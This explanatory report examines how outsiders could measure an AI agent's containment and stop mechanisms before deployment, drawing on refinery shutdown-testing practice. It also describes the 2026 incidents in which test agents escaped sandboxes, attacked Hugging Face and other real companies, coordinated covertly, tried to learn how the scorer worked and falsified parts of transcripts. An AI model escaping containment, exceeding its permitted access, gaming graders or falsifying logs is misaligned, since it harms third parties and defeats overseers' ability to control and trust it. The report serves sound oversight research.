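# Independent measurement of an AI system's containment and shutdown before deployment: methods and limits

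## What an outside party would measure, and when

Independent measurement of containment and shutdown means that someone other than an AI system's developer checks, before deployment, whether the technical limits on the system hold and whether people can switch it off. Refineries and chemical plants have long had emergency shutdown systems, which halt a process when conditions become hazardous, and engineers test them. For AI, independent measurement is still mostly a proposal. Developers state that they can contain and stop their systems, and some laws now require an off switch, but outsiders have little evidence of whether the switch works. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 briefing for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, includes how to verify that the intervention worked among the questions that any shutdown order would raise.

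Agents make it hard to decide what to measure and when. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, running code or delegating work. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, required each system, among other things, to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own, have write access to a computer and choose its own tools.

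Suppose a company uses an agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one over a weekend. The agent writes a conversion script and runs it on a rented server. It has two other agents check the copied records, schedules a job for 3 a.m. to copy any late changes, and holds a cloud credential that lets it start more servers at the company's expense. At 11 p.m. an engineer notices that records are going missing and presses Stop. The vendor has assured the company that the agent "can be shut down". That could mean only that the program behind the button ends, or also that the two checking agents end, the 3 a.m. job never runs and the credential stops working. The vendor may instead have meant that the model will halt if the engineer types a request to halt.

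A model asked to send an email only outputs a request, as Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026). A program with access to the email account does the sending. That program is part of the harness, the software that passes the model its inputs, carries out its tool calls, and starts or ends its run. Perez argues that because the harness is conventional software, conventional measures such as revoking a key or cutting a connection will shut it down whatever the model produces.

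The stop mechanism is everything that must work for an authorised person or program to halt the system, from the command to the end of the last action. In the example, it includes the button, the harness, the scheduler and the cloud provider's procedure for cancelling keys. Strong AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) puts it. No one owner controls all the places where a halt is possible, and Feldgoise and colleagues note that the party with technical control at a given level may not be the developer.

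The stop time is the interval between a stop command and a stated end point. Suppose the engineer presses Stop at 11 p.m. The main program ends two seconds later, the checking agents finish their current batch after forty seconds, and the scheduled job starts at 3 a.m. and takes ten minutes. The stop time is two seconds, forty seconds, or four hours and ten minutes, depending on the end point that the tester stated. Work that continues or begins after the command is residual activity, including any use of a key that nobody has cancelled. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes a worse case, in which a program starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so stopping the agent triggers the task.

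The vendor's assurance also depends on what the agent can reach. A containment boundary is the set of technical limits on that reach, such as which networks, files, credentials and tools the agent can use. The migration agent might have access to two databases and one cloud account, with no route to the public internet. Shutdown depends on this boundary too because, as Lu notes, it can end only activity that is still under the operator's control. If the agent has already altered another organisation's system, even a switch that works perfectly is too late to prevent that change. An outside party therefore needs to measure both the boundary and the switch to test the vendor's claim.

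### Capability, state and behaviour

"It can be shut down" combines three claims that need different evidence. A documented capability is a statement in a policy, manual or contract that a switch exists. An actual state is a fact about one system on one day, in this case that the switch is connected and works in this configuration. A configuration is the exact model version, harness, permissions, network rules and settings to which a measurement applies. Model behaviour is what the model does when told to halt. Shutdown compliance is whether the model halts when an authorised operator tells it to, as distinct from an operator or program ending its run from outside.

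Most public evidence concerns documented capability. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of their 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop. Four others ran autonomously with no documented stop, and on some business platforms the only choice was to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. The researchers read public material and wrote to developers but did not test the agents, so some of the documented switches may not work, and some of the four agents without one may have a switch that nobody wrote down. Some public evidence describes only a goal, such as OpenAI's "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which Axios reported in September 2026.

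An outside party has to run a system to find out whether its containment and shutdown work. In *AgentStripes*, a scheme for grading released agents, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) credit an emergency stop only if halting "actually stops the ongoing work". They also grade the evidence for a feature separately from the feature. Documentation gets a weight of 0.50, code 0.70, the developer's own runs 0.85 and a test suite that anyone can rerun 0.95, while tests in the assessor's sandbox, or by a further independent party, get 1.00. They want runs because a setting can switch off an approval step in production, and reading the code does not reveal this. Their scale runs from zero to seven stripes, and when they assessed 30 public agents from code and documents alone, none could earn more than two.

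Naik and colleagues present the weights as uncalibrated conventions, and giving a stop mechanism half credit for a document seems generous. Their scheme is also lenient in treating the emergency stop as an "emerging" practice, which can raise an agent's score but never lower it. A separate, ordinary item does cover whether anyone can pause or stop a run from outside.

Model behaviour needs a different test. *ShutdownMod* (2026) takes recorded agent runs, inserts a shutdown request partway through and records whether the agent halts or continues. The harness lets the agent check a signature on the request to tell a real order from a forged one. This matters because readiness to stop is not desirable if anyone can give the order. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights to a stranger who had changed his display name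 to match the owner's.

Good evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. The migration model might halt at the first request while the 3 a.m. job still runs, and a properly connected switch will stop a model that would have ignored every request. But if the agent's permissions let it edit the harness or disable the button, whether the switch works also depends on the model's behaviour. Perez concludes that a stop must rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. A tester can check much of that condition without predicting the model's behaviour, by examining what the agent's credentials allow it to access.

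### Fixing the state before the run

A fixation is an independent party's record of the measured state of a stop mechanism or containment boundary, made before the system runs. The record is dated and tamper-evident, identifies the configuration measured, and is kept outside the developer's control.

Identifying the configuration means describing it exactly enough that someone else can later check the system against the description. For files, a cryptographic hash does this. It is a short fingerprint computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters a single character. A model that runs on the vendor's computers is harder to identify, since the outsider may see only a version name and the replies. Any change to the configuration can make the result obsolete. Under the rules of Naik and colleagues, a grade lapses with the next release, and evidence from runs that depend on a remote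 model lapses when that model service changes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each certification to state the conditions it depends on, including the model version, the safety configuration and the deployment pathway.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as a guide for third-party evaluators. It recommends defining the measurement before starting and measuring sub-components separately. For the migration agent, separate measurement would mean one figure for the main program and another for the delegated work, plus a check on whether the scheduled job ran and an attempt to use the old key. The guide is of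 limited help beyond that point because it doesn't cover tests of agents or the configuration of sandboxes.

An independent verifier, which can be a party or a program, must then judge whether the control worked, using evidence that neither the agent nor the control can alter. In Lu's example, a network control should block connections to the public internet. The verifier examines a separately collected trace of network traffic, rather than the control's own report, to see whether a test connection got through. For the Stop button, the harness's message that the agent has stopped could not serve as this evidence, but a cloud provider's list of running machines could, provided that the agent's key does not allow it to edit the list.

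"Before execution" has to mean before the run that the record is about, because nobody can time a stop without running something. The tester stops the agent during a rehearsal on copied data and writes down the result, and only then does the real migration begin. AI systems can also cause harm during evaluation, as Lu stresses and as the 2026 escapes from test environments showed, so the tester needs to measure the boundary around the rehearsal before the agent enters it. An ordinary script can make a first measurement by trying a series of forbidden connections with no agent present.

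After something goes wrong, investigators conduct a post-incident review, using logs and other traces to reconstruct what the system and its controls did. An event programme from NIST (2026), the US standards agency, lists post-incident activity as the last of four phases of incident response. By that phase, investigators have to work with whatever traces remain.

The record of a fixation must be kept where the developer cannot change it. The tester can lodge the record, or just its hash, with a regulator, an insurer or a timestamping service. In a later dispute, anyone with the record can recompute the hash and see whether the text has changed since it was lodged. This protects the record against editing, but it does not prove that the tester measured well or that the system that ran on the night in question was the one the tester examined. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of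 assurance, of which only the highest can rule out serious deception by a developer, and they consider the top two not yet feasible.

Fixation is not an established term in this sense, but it resembles several established practices. In a commissioning test, engineers try out an installed system on site before it enters service. Conformity assessment checks a product, process or organisation against stated requirements. Forensic examiners take a fingerprint of a disk when they copy it so that a court can later confirm that the copy is unaltered, though they usually do this after the event, while a fixation comes before it. Among proposals for AI, a close match is *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a certificate that ties one agent version to validated properties and is required before deployment. The paper cites software standards for aircraft,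 medical devices and cars as precedents and finds no equivalent for enterprise agents in regulated industries. But its certificate covers how an agent behaves, and much of a stop mechanism lies outside the agent.

### Who counts as independent

BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* explains that ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work beyond financial audits, distinguishes the party that owns the subject matter, the party that measures it, the party that commissions the work and the practitioner who gives the assurance. The owner and the measurer may be the same, so a vendor could time its own Stop button, hire a practitioner to review the figures and advertise independent assurance. Judging how independent a measurement is therefore requires knowing who chose the tests, who ran them, who holds the evidence and who paid.

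Developers now choose much of what is measured. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading developers' own association, describes a process in which internal teams assess a model's capabilities and safeguards, and third parties may confirm or supplement their work. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, was more critical in a talk covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors define the metrics and criteria. This matters for a Stop button because a vendor that chooses the end point can time the shutdown only until the main program stops, and publish a result of two seconds.

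Naik and colleagues classify testers using terms from the standard ISO/IEC 17000. The developer is the first party, an adopter of the agent is the second, and someone independent of both is the third. Brundage and colleagues do not consider an internal audit team independent, even if it is separate from the product teams. They also want test environments in which the developer can neither watch nor influence the tests, so that it cannot prepare for them.

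Whoever selects the evidence can influence the verdict as much as whoever runs the test. Naik and colleagues had language models grade agents on general engineering quality, not shutdown. When the models judged the same evidence a second time, 27 of 30 agents kept their grade; when the evidence changed, only 11 of 22 did. Developers sometimes have good reasons to restrict access, and Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference only where a company refuses access without adequate justification.

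Payment is the hardest of the four to arrange. Brundage and colleagues hold that a fee should never depend on the result, but that this is not enough because an auditor may still want the next contract. Other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI auditors may need a higher threshold because there are so few frontier developers to audit. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the companies pool their money in a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the founding members. This would make assessors less financially dependent on the developers they assess, though the industry would still be paying for its own inspection.

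## How process plants test an emergency shutdown before start-up

A refinery vessel that holds flammable liquid under pressure needs a way to stop the inflow if the pressure climbs too high. A sensor measures the pressure, and when the reading passes a set limit, a small computer called the logic solver closes a valve on the feed pipe. The sensor, logic solver and valve form a safety instrumented system. Engineers keep it separate from the plant's ordinary control system because a fault in the control system may cause the pressure to rise.

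The main international standard for these systems in the process industry is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. A second edition replaced the first, IEC (2003), in 2016, and IEC (2026) still lists it as current, with a 2017 amendment. The first edition requires engineers to design the system to a written specification. This defines the safe state that the shutdown must reach, the time allowed for reaching it, and what counts as success for each output, such as how tightly a valve must shut. Testers can therefore measure the shutdown against a stated end point, which the vendor's assurance about the migration agent lacked.

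### Checks before hazardous material enters

After installation, commissioning engineers get the system working by connecting the power, calibrating the instruments and checking that the parts communicate. Validation must then show that the installed system meets every item in the specification. Project teams very often assume that successful commissioning is enough, according to The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), guidance from a British membership body on the 2016 edition. A valve that closes on command has passed commissioning, but validation might also require the tester to measure how long the valve takes to close, how much it leaks once closed and how long the pressure takes to vent.

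IEC also requires validation under abnormal conditions, in which the tester checks what the system does when a sensor gives an impossible reading, when the electricity or compressed air fails, and when the supply returns. The manual shutdown switch has to work too. Afterwards someone must remove every bypass and artificial signal used in the test, since a forgotten bypass would leave the plant running without its protection.

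A functional safety assessment is wider than validation because the assessors also judge whether the specification was right. IEC requires at least one assessment before the hazards are present. The assessors confirm, among other things, that the plant has carried out a hazard assessment, resolved earlier recommendations, completed validation and trained its staff. The 61508 Association attributes almost half of past serious incidents to errors in specification, and notes that assessors commonly find specifications that do not fully define how fast a shutdown must act and what counts as success. At the end, the assessors recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection.

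IEC's first edition requires only one member of the assessment team to be a senior, competent person from outside the project's design team, and that person can work for the company that owns the plant. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a page from a supplier of control systems, explains that the required independence depends on the safety integrity level, a grade from 1 to 4 for how reliably the shutdown must work. As the level rises, the minimum moves from an independent person to an independent department and then to an independent organisation. IEC also entitles the team to all relevant information on request, a right that an outside tester of an AI system would also need.

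US law leaves the check to the employer. The federal rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, set out in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires a pre-startup safety review for new plants and for significant modifications. Before hazardous chemicals enter a new plant, the employer must confirm four things:

- construction and equipment match the design specifications
- adequate safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place
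- the employer has analysed the hazards and dealt with the resulting recommendations
- every employee who will operate the process has completed training.

None of these requires an outside assessor or a live trip of the shutdown system. A separate part of the rule requires inspections and tests of emergency shutdown systems, at intervals consistent with manufacturers' recommendations and good engineering practice. Chemical Processing's *Perform A Proper Pre-Startup Safety Review* (2018) warns that plants with tight schedules and budgets may be tempted to rush the review or neglect it completely.

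### Failures that stay hidden

A shutdown system that passes its test at start-up can still fail later, because parts deteriorate. Some failures are obvious, as when a valve closes for no reason and production stops. But a valve that has seized open goes unnoticed until it has to close, because it is open during normal operation anyway. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure, and they look for such failures with proof tests, which are periodic tests of the whole shutdown system. In Britain, inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, check this work at major hazard sites using HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*.

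How much protection a given test interval buys follows from a short calculation, which Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*, set out for a single device. Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures per hour, and assume that it is constant. The probability that the device has failed within t hours of a perfect test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt while λt stays below about 0.1. If T is the interval between tests, this probability climbs from zero just after one test to about λT just before the next. The average over the interval is the average probability of failure on demand, or PFD:

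PFD ≈ λT/2

With λ = 1×10⁻⁶ per hour and a test every year (T = 8,760 hours), the PFD is about 0.0044, so the device would fail in roughly one emergency out of 228. That falls within safety integrity level 2, which covers PFDs from 0.001 up to 0.01. Level 1 covers PFDs from 0.01 up to 0.1, and each higher level is ten times stricter than the one below. The test interval alone can change the level. In an example from Green and Bell, a system with a failure rate of 1.6×10⁻⁶ per hour has a PFD of 0.007 if the plant tests it every year and 0.014 if it tests every two years, so the same equipment drops from level 2 to level 1.

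The formula assumes that each test finds every dangerous failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, a set of university lecture slides, give a version for incomplete tests. Let c be the share of dangerous failures that the test can find, and let T′ be the time until a complete overhaul reveals the rest:

PFD ≈ cλT/2 + (1 − c)λT′/2

Suppose the yearly test finds 90 per cent of the failures and the others stay hidden for 20 years, or 175,200 hours. The first term comes to 0.0039 and the second to 0.0088, which gives a PFD of about 0.0127. The tenth of failures that the test misses contributes more than twice as much as the nine tenths that it can find, and the device is now at level 1. The same calculation for other shares gives these results:

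| Share of dangerous failures the yearly test can find | Average PFD | Emergencies per failure | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0044 | 228 | 2 |
| 95% | 0.0085 | 117 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.0127 | 79 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.0293 | 34 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.0460 | 22 | 1 |

On these assumptions, the device loses its level 2 rating if the share drops below about 93 per cent. Real tests can fall well short of that. Valve Magazine (2017) gives a typical figure of about 70 per cent for a test that only confirms that a valve can travel its full distance, and says the figure may be much lower if the valve must also shut tightly.

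Tests miss failures for practical reasons. HSE's guidance mentions canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, which a test would destroy, and parts that workers cannot test without exposing themselves to toxic or flammable material. Green and Bell add that some tests take place under conditions unlike normal operation, and that some testers do not check that a valve closes fully. The share of failures that a test catches is also partly a matter of judgement. Lloyd, who studied proof tests of emergency shutdown valves, describes managing subjective expert data as a weakness of the traditional analysis. A probability of failure on demand (PFD) given to three decimal places can therefore depend on an estimate of this share.

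### Moving the valve part of the way

The most informative test of a shutdown valve is to close it completely, but that often means stopping the plant, which halts production. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that shutting down and restarting also carry some risk. Many plants therefore use partial-stroke testing, in which the valve moves perhaps 15 per cent of the way towards closure and then returns. This shows whether the valve has stuck without disturbing the process.

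HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* shows the effect with illustrative figures. The valve has 0.016 dangerous failures a year, and the plant shuts down for a full test every four years, so the PFD is 0.032. A partial stroke can reveal a stuck valve or a faulty solenoid (the part that releases the air holding the valve open), which together account for 0.009 failures a year. The other 0.007 come from the valve failing to close fully and from various unknown faults, which a partial stroke cannot reveal. If the plant adds a partial stroke every three months, the PFD falls to 0.015. Even a partial stroke every hour could not bring it below 0.014, because the remaining faults can still go undetected for up to four years, until the next full test.

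Plants accept the partial test because it disrupts production little and, in this example, more than halves the risk. Rausand and Lundteigen also describe plants adding partial strokes so that they can wait longer between full tests, which lowers operating costs but leaves the PFD unchanged. More tests therefore do not necessarily mean a safer plant, because safety also depends on what each test covers and how long the plant waits between full tests.

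### What a test of an AI stop mechanism can borrow

The practice of testing the whole chain applies directly to AI systems. IEC requires proof tests to cover the sensor, the logic solver and the valve, since a shutdown fails if any one of them does. For the migration agent, a full test would run from the button to the last scheduled job and the cancelled key. Pausing the agent for a few seconds would be like a partial-stroke test. It would show that the command reaches the harness without losing the company's weekend of work, but it would not show whether a shutdown stops the 3 a.m. job. HSE's arithmetic suggests that, however often the vendor pauses the agent, the untested parts would come to account for most of the risk.

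Plants also have useful rules about keeping protections separate. Axios reports that AI companies are experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they need. IEC requires plant designers to assess whether one cause could disable several protective layers together, or a protective layer along with the control system. It also requires them to assume that an ordinary control system used for protection reduces risk by a factor of less than ten, unless that system meets the safety standards. By the same logic, a Stop button that works only through the harness, which also runs the agent, should be relied on less than a separate means of cutting the agent's network access and credentials.

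The plant's test records carry over to AI agents with one addition. IEC and the US rule in eCFR both require the date of each test, the tester's name, a description, the result and a serial number or other identifier of the equipment. The 61508 Association complains that many experienced engineers do not see why the serial number matters, although without it nobody can tell which item the tester checked. For an agent, the exact configuration takes the place of the serial number. Green and Bell also want the record to describe the equipment's state when the tester found it and when the tester left it, so that a same-day repair does not conceal a shutdown that would have failed. But under both sets of rules the plant keeps its own test records, which a fixation would not allow.

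Repeat testing also applies to AI systems, though changes to the system matter more than the time since the last test. If a developer changes the configuration every week, the results of an annual test apply to only one week's configuration. IEC requires a full proof test after any change to the shutdown system's program, unless a review and a partial test can show that the change is correct. The US rule requires employers to assess changes to a process in advance, but exempts replacements that satisfy the design specification. A new model version under an old name would not obviously qualify for that exemption, because nobody has a complete specification of a model's behaviour to compare it with.

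The failure rate λ does not carry over to AI agents. Estimating a rate requires many similar devices that fail at random, as valves do when they wear. In Green and Bell's example, 750 devices run under the same conditions for ten years and have 14 dangerous failures, which gives a rate of about 2×10⁻⁷ per hour. No agent configuration is likely to exist in such numbers or for so long. More fundamentally, software does not wear out. A harness that fails to cancel scheduled jobs does so because someone wrote it that way, and it will fail again whenever the same conditions return. The IEC calls such faults systematic failures and says they cannot be quantified statistically because the events that lead to them are hard to predict.

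A shutdown system's probability of failure on demand (PFD) covers less than it appears to, because it leaves out systematic failures. The 61508 Association estimates that at least 90 per cent of failures in safety functions are preventable to some degree, and it classes preventable failures as systematic. Plants try to prevent them through clear specifications, competent staff, independent review and control of changes, but the association acknowledges that an assessor's judgement of whether these measures are sufficient is highly subjective. Giving an AI stop mechanism a PFD would therefore use only the part of plant practice that deals with the smaller share of failures.

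IEC notes that simulating the cause of a systematic fault can trigger it, so a tester who suspects the scheduler can set up a job, press Stop and see whether the job runs. One well-chosen trial of this kind may reveal more than a hundred repetitions of an easy one, although repeated trials still help where timing or the model's output varies. The comparison with a valve is weakest for the model's output, because a model, unlike a valve, may recognise a test and behave differently. This matters wherever the stop depends on the model's cooperation.

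## The 2026 escapes from test environments, and what reviews afterwards could show

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A sandbox is an isolated virtual computer that limits what a program can reach. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had also entered real organisations' systems during tests. Most of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from reviews done afterwards, largely by the companies whose containment failed.

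### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran them without many of the safeguards it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could reach Artifactory, a service on OpenAI's network that downloaded software packages for them. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet.

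The agents also used the service to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI meant them to work separately. Of the tasks mentioned in the messages, 93 per cent were among the 198 that no model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to get a passing score, and some turned to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold useful material.

The trouble began well before July, as the dates in OpenAI's technical report show:

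| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs reach the internet through the package service. Around this time an internal team notices some of the activity. |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run that is misusing the service. On-call staff advise that stopping the run is not required. |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out the service. OpenAI finds that an intruder has had administrator access, and rebuilds it. |
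| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's production servers and copy credentials, private data and source code. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion. |
| 19 July | A security alert reaches OpenAI at 12:03 UTC. Responders begin stopping the runs at 17:37. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. |
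| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement. |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a monitoring system that uses language models to separate real threats from routine security signals. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials, but it did not know whose model had attacked it.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, the agents' activity on OpenAI's own network triggered an alert at the company. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*, Willison (2026) highlights that OpenAI learned of its own role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials the agents had obtained and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

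The length of the incident depends on where one starts counting. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline, in which the recovered actions run from 9 July to 13 July, about four and a half days. The Decoder gives two and a half days, which is close to the time between the first breach of a production server and the last recovered action. The runs inside OpenAI went on longer, and responders began to stop them more than eleven days after the agents had regained internet access.

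Five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert on 19 July and the first stop. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a host machine and created an administrator account. OpenAI's timeline gives when responders began stopping the runs but not when the last run ended, so outsiders cannot calculate a stop time from it.

Responders also had to remove some of what the agents had created separately. Early on 20 July they shut down six groups of containers started by the models and removed 22 administrator accounts the models had made. OpenAI then widened the shutdown to the whole family of research models behind most of the activity. By 23 July staff had reported that all of the family's workloads were shut down, but on 29 July the company found another version still running. OpenAI evidently did not have a complete list of what was running, which an operator needs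 to shut everything down.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and describes the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. By the next day it had identified three incidents.

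All of them took place in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside firm, had supplied the environments. The prompts told Anthropic's model, Claude, that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the companies had left the access open. Neither company knew this until the search. A fourth incident came to light in August, and Anthropic reported it in a longer assessment in September. The four incidents covered seven runs:

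- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In its written reasoning it acknowledged that the system was real, but it continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package during the hour or so that it was available. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that system's credentials to enter the company's database.
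- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.
- In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task.

Other developers had similar cases. CNN reported in August 2026 that Meta had confirmed one of its models entered another company's systems during testing. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. At the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats that case separately because the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

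### What the reviews had to work with

Three organisations reviewed the OpenAI incident. Besides the two companies, OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The reviewers had different evidence, and each left different questions open:

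| Reviewer | Evidence | Who held it | What the review established | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | More than 17,000 recorded agent actions, and its own platform logs | Hugging Face, after recovering agent logs from a third party's machine | How the agents got in, and which data and credentials they reached | At first, whose model it was; later, the content of some encrypted commands |
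| OpenAI | Records of training and test runs, the models' written reasoning, security logs | OpenAI | Which models took part, how the boundary failed, and earlier signs going back to April | How much the models' training contributed to the behaviour |
| METR | About 1,300 run transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | OpenAI | How roughly 1,200 agents cooperated, and that about 700 joined the attack | Why many runs ended early on 12 July; a small part of the agents' communication |
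| Anthropic | 141,006 transcripts, then about 481 million | Anthropic | Which models reached real systems, and what they did there | How far the models' statements about being in a simulation reflected their internal state; the root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning |

Hugging Face was partly lucky in the evidence it obtained. The agents had used another company's customer account as a base for the attack, and Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine while it was fighting the intrusion. Without those logs, it would have had only the traces on its own servers. When it tried to analyse the logs, commercial models refused to process the attack data. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to a Chinese model that it could run on its own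 computers.

The reviews disagree about why the agents attacked. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they were trying to steal the solutions to the test. METR, which could read the models' reasoning, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had the answer they needed but wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. METR's explanation seems better supported, since it draws on evidence Hugging Face did not have, but it relies on records the agents had tried to falsify.

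Some of those attempts succeeded. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, in each case on a small scale. OpenAI states in its technical report that no attempt it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless OpenAI means that the logs accurately recorded misleading commands. Either way, an investigator cannot treat an agent's transcript as a complete record of what the agent did.

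OpenAI also set the terms of METR's access. METR's team worked at the company for six days. The review covered 26 June to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose, and excluded the earlier training runs, the later attack on OpenAI's own network and the company's response. The figure of five and a half hours between the alert and the first stop therefore comes from OpenAI's account, though the company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings.

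OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, and it allowed METR to quote only thirty extracts from the models' reasoning. METR states that it knows of no important redactions beyond those it marks. It took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but an investigator that needs a company's goodwill for its next investigation has a conflict of interest even if it isn't paid.

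Publication was slow and uneven. By 28 July, Hugging Face had issued a 23-page report, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its first notice. Until then, OpenAI had not named the service that its agents had exploited. OpenAI's 37-page technical report and METR's 91-page analysis followed on 26 August, according to Fortune (2026). To its credit, OpenAI published the advice given on 27 June, which no one outside the company could otherwise have learned of.

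Anthropic's review shows that a search can miss incidents even when the records survive. The first search used AI agents to find relevant transcripts and missed a whole set from runs with internet access. Staff came across that set, which contained the January incident, in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no further cases of similar severity.

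Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it wrote that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise because they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that what the models had written about themselves did not justify such strong claims. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run in isolation, they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic now describes the model's behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness, although it did not find that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

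### Reviewing afterwards and measuring beforehand

A review examines a real failure in the conditions where it occurred. This is a large advantage with agents, because few testers would have thought to check whether hundreds of agents on separate tasks could set up a message board in a package service, divide the work among themselves and attack another company. METR found that no single agent could have achieved some of the results, so a tester who ran the agents one at a time would have missed those results.

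Unlike investigators of a refinery fire, AI developers can restart a run from the middle. Anthropic loaded its models with the transcript up to a chosen point, changed one detail and let them continue. When it did this with the research model that had stopped its attack, the model carried on attacking in most of the new runs, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. By varying the detail they change, reviewers can test possible causes instead of only proposing them. But the method works only while the developer keeps the model and the transcripts, and the simulated surroundings are never identical to the real ones.

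A review's greatest weakness is that it comes after the harm. By then, credentials have leaked and strangers' computers have run the malicious package. Anthropic found the January incident only about seven months later, and neither of the two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion. The findings also depend on which logs survive, whether anyone searches the right ones and what the company decides to release. Even an honest company may have no record of how the environment was set up on the day.

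Unlike a review afterwards, a test beforehand lets the tester choose the conditions, decide what to record and keep the evidence beyond the agents' reach. If the boundary fails during the test, the run does not start and nobody outside is harmed. But a test covers only the cases that someone thought of. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no solution within its permitted scope, and they did not reveal misbehaviour this severe.

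Each method also supports the other. With a fixation on file, an investigator could tell whether a boundary had failed during the run or had never existed. In Anthropic's case it had never existed, and the company had to search its transcripts to find that out. Each review, in turn, adds cases to the next test. Anthropic has since built an exercise modelled on its own incidents, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80 per cent of trials, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower figure means for real systems.

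### Would a test beforehand have found these failures?

In Anthropic's incidents, a script that tried to reach several public addresses before the evaluation began could probably have shown that the environment was not sealed. Anthropic says that carefully validating every path to the internet would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

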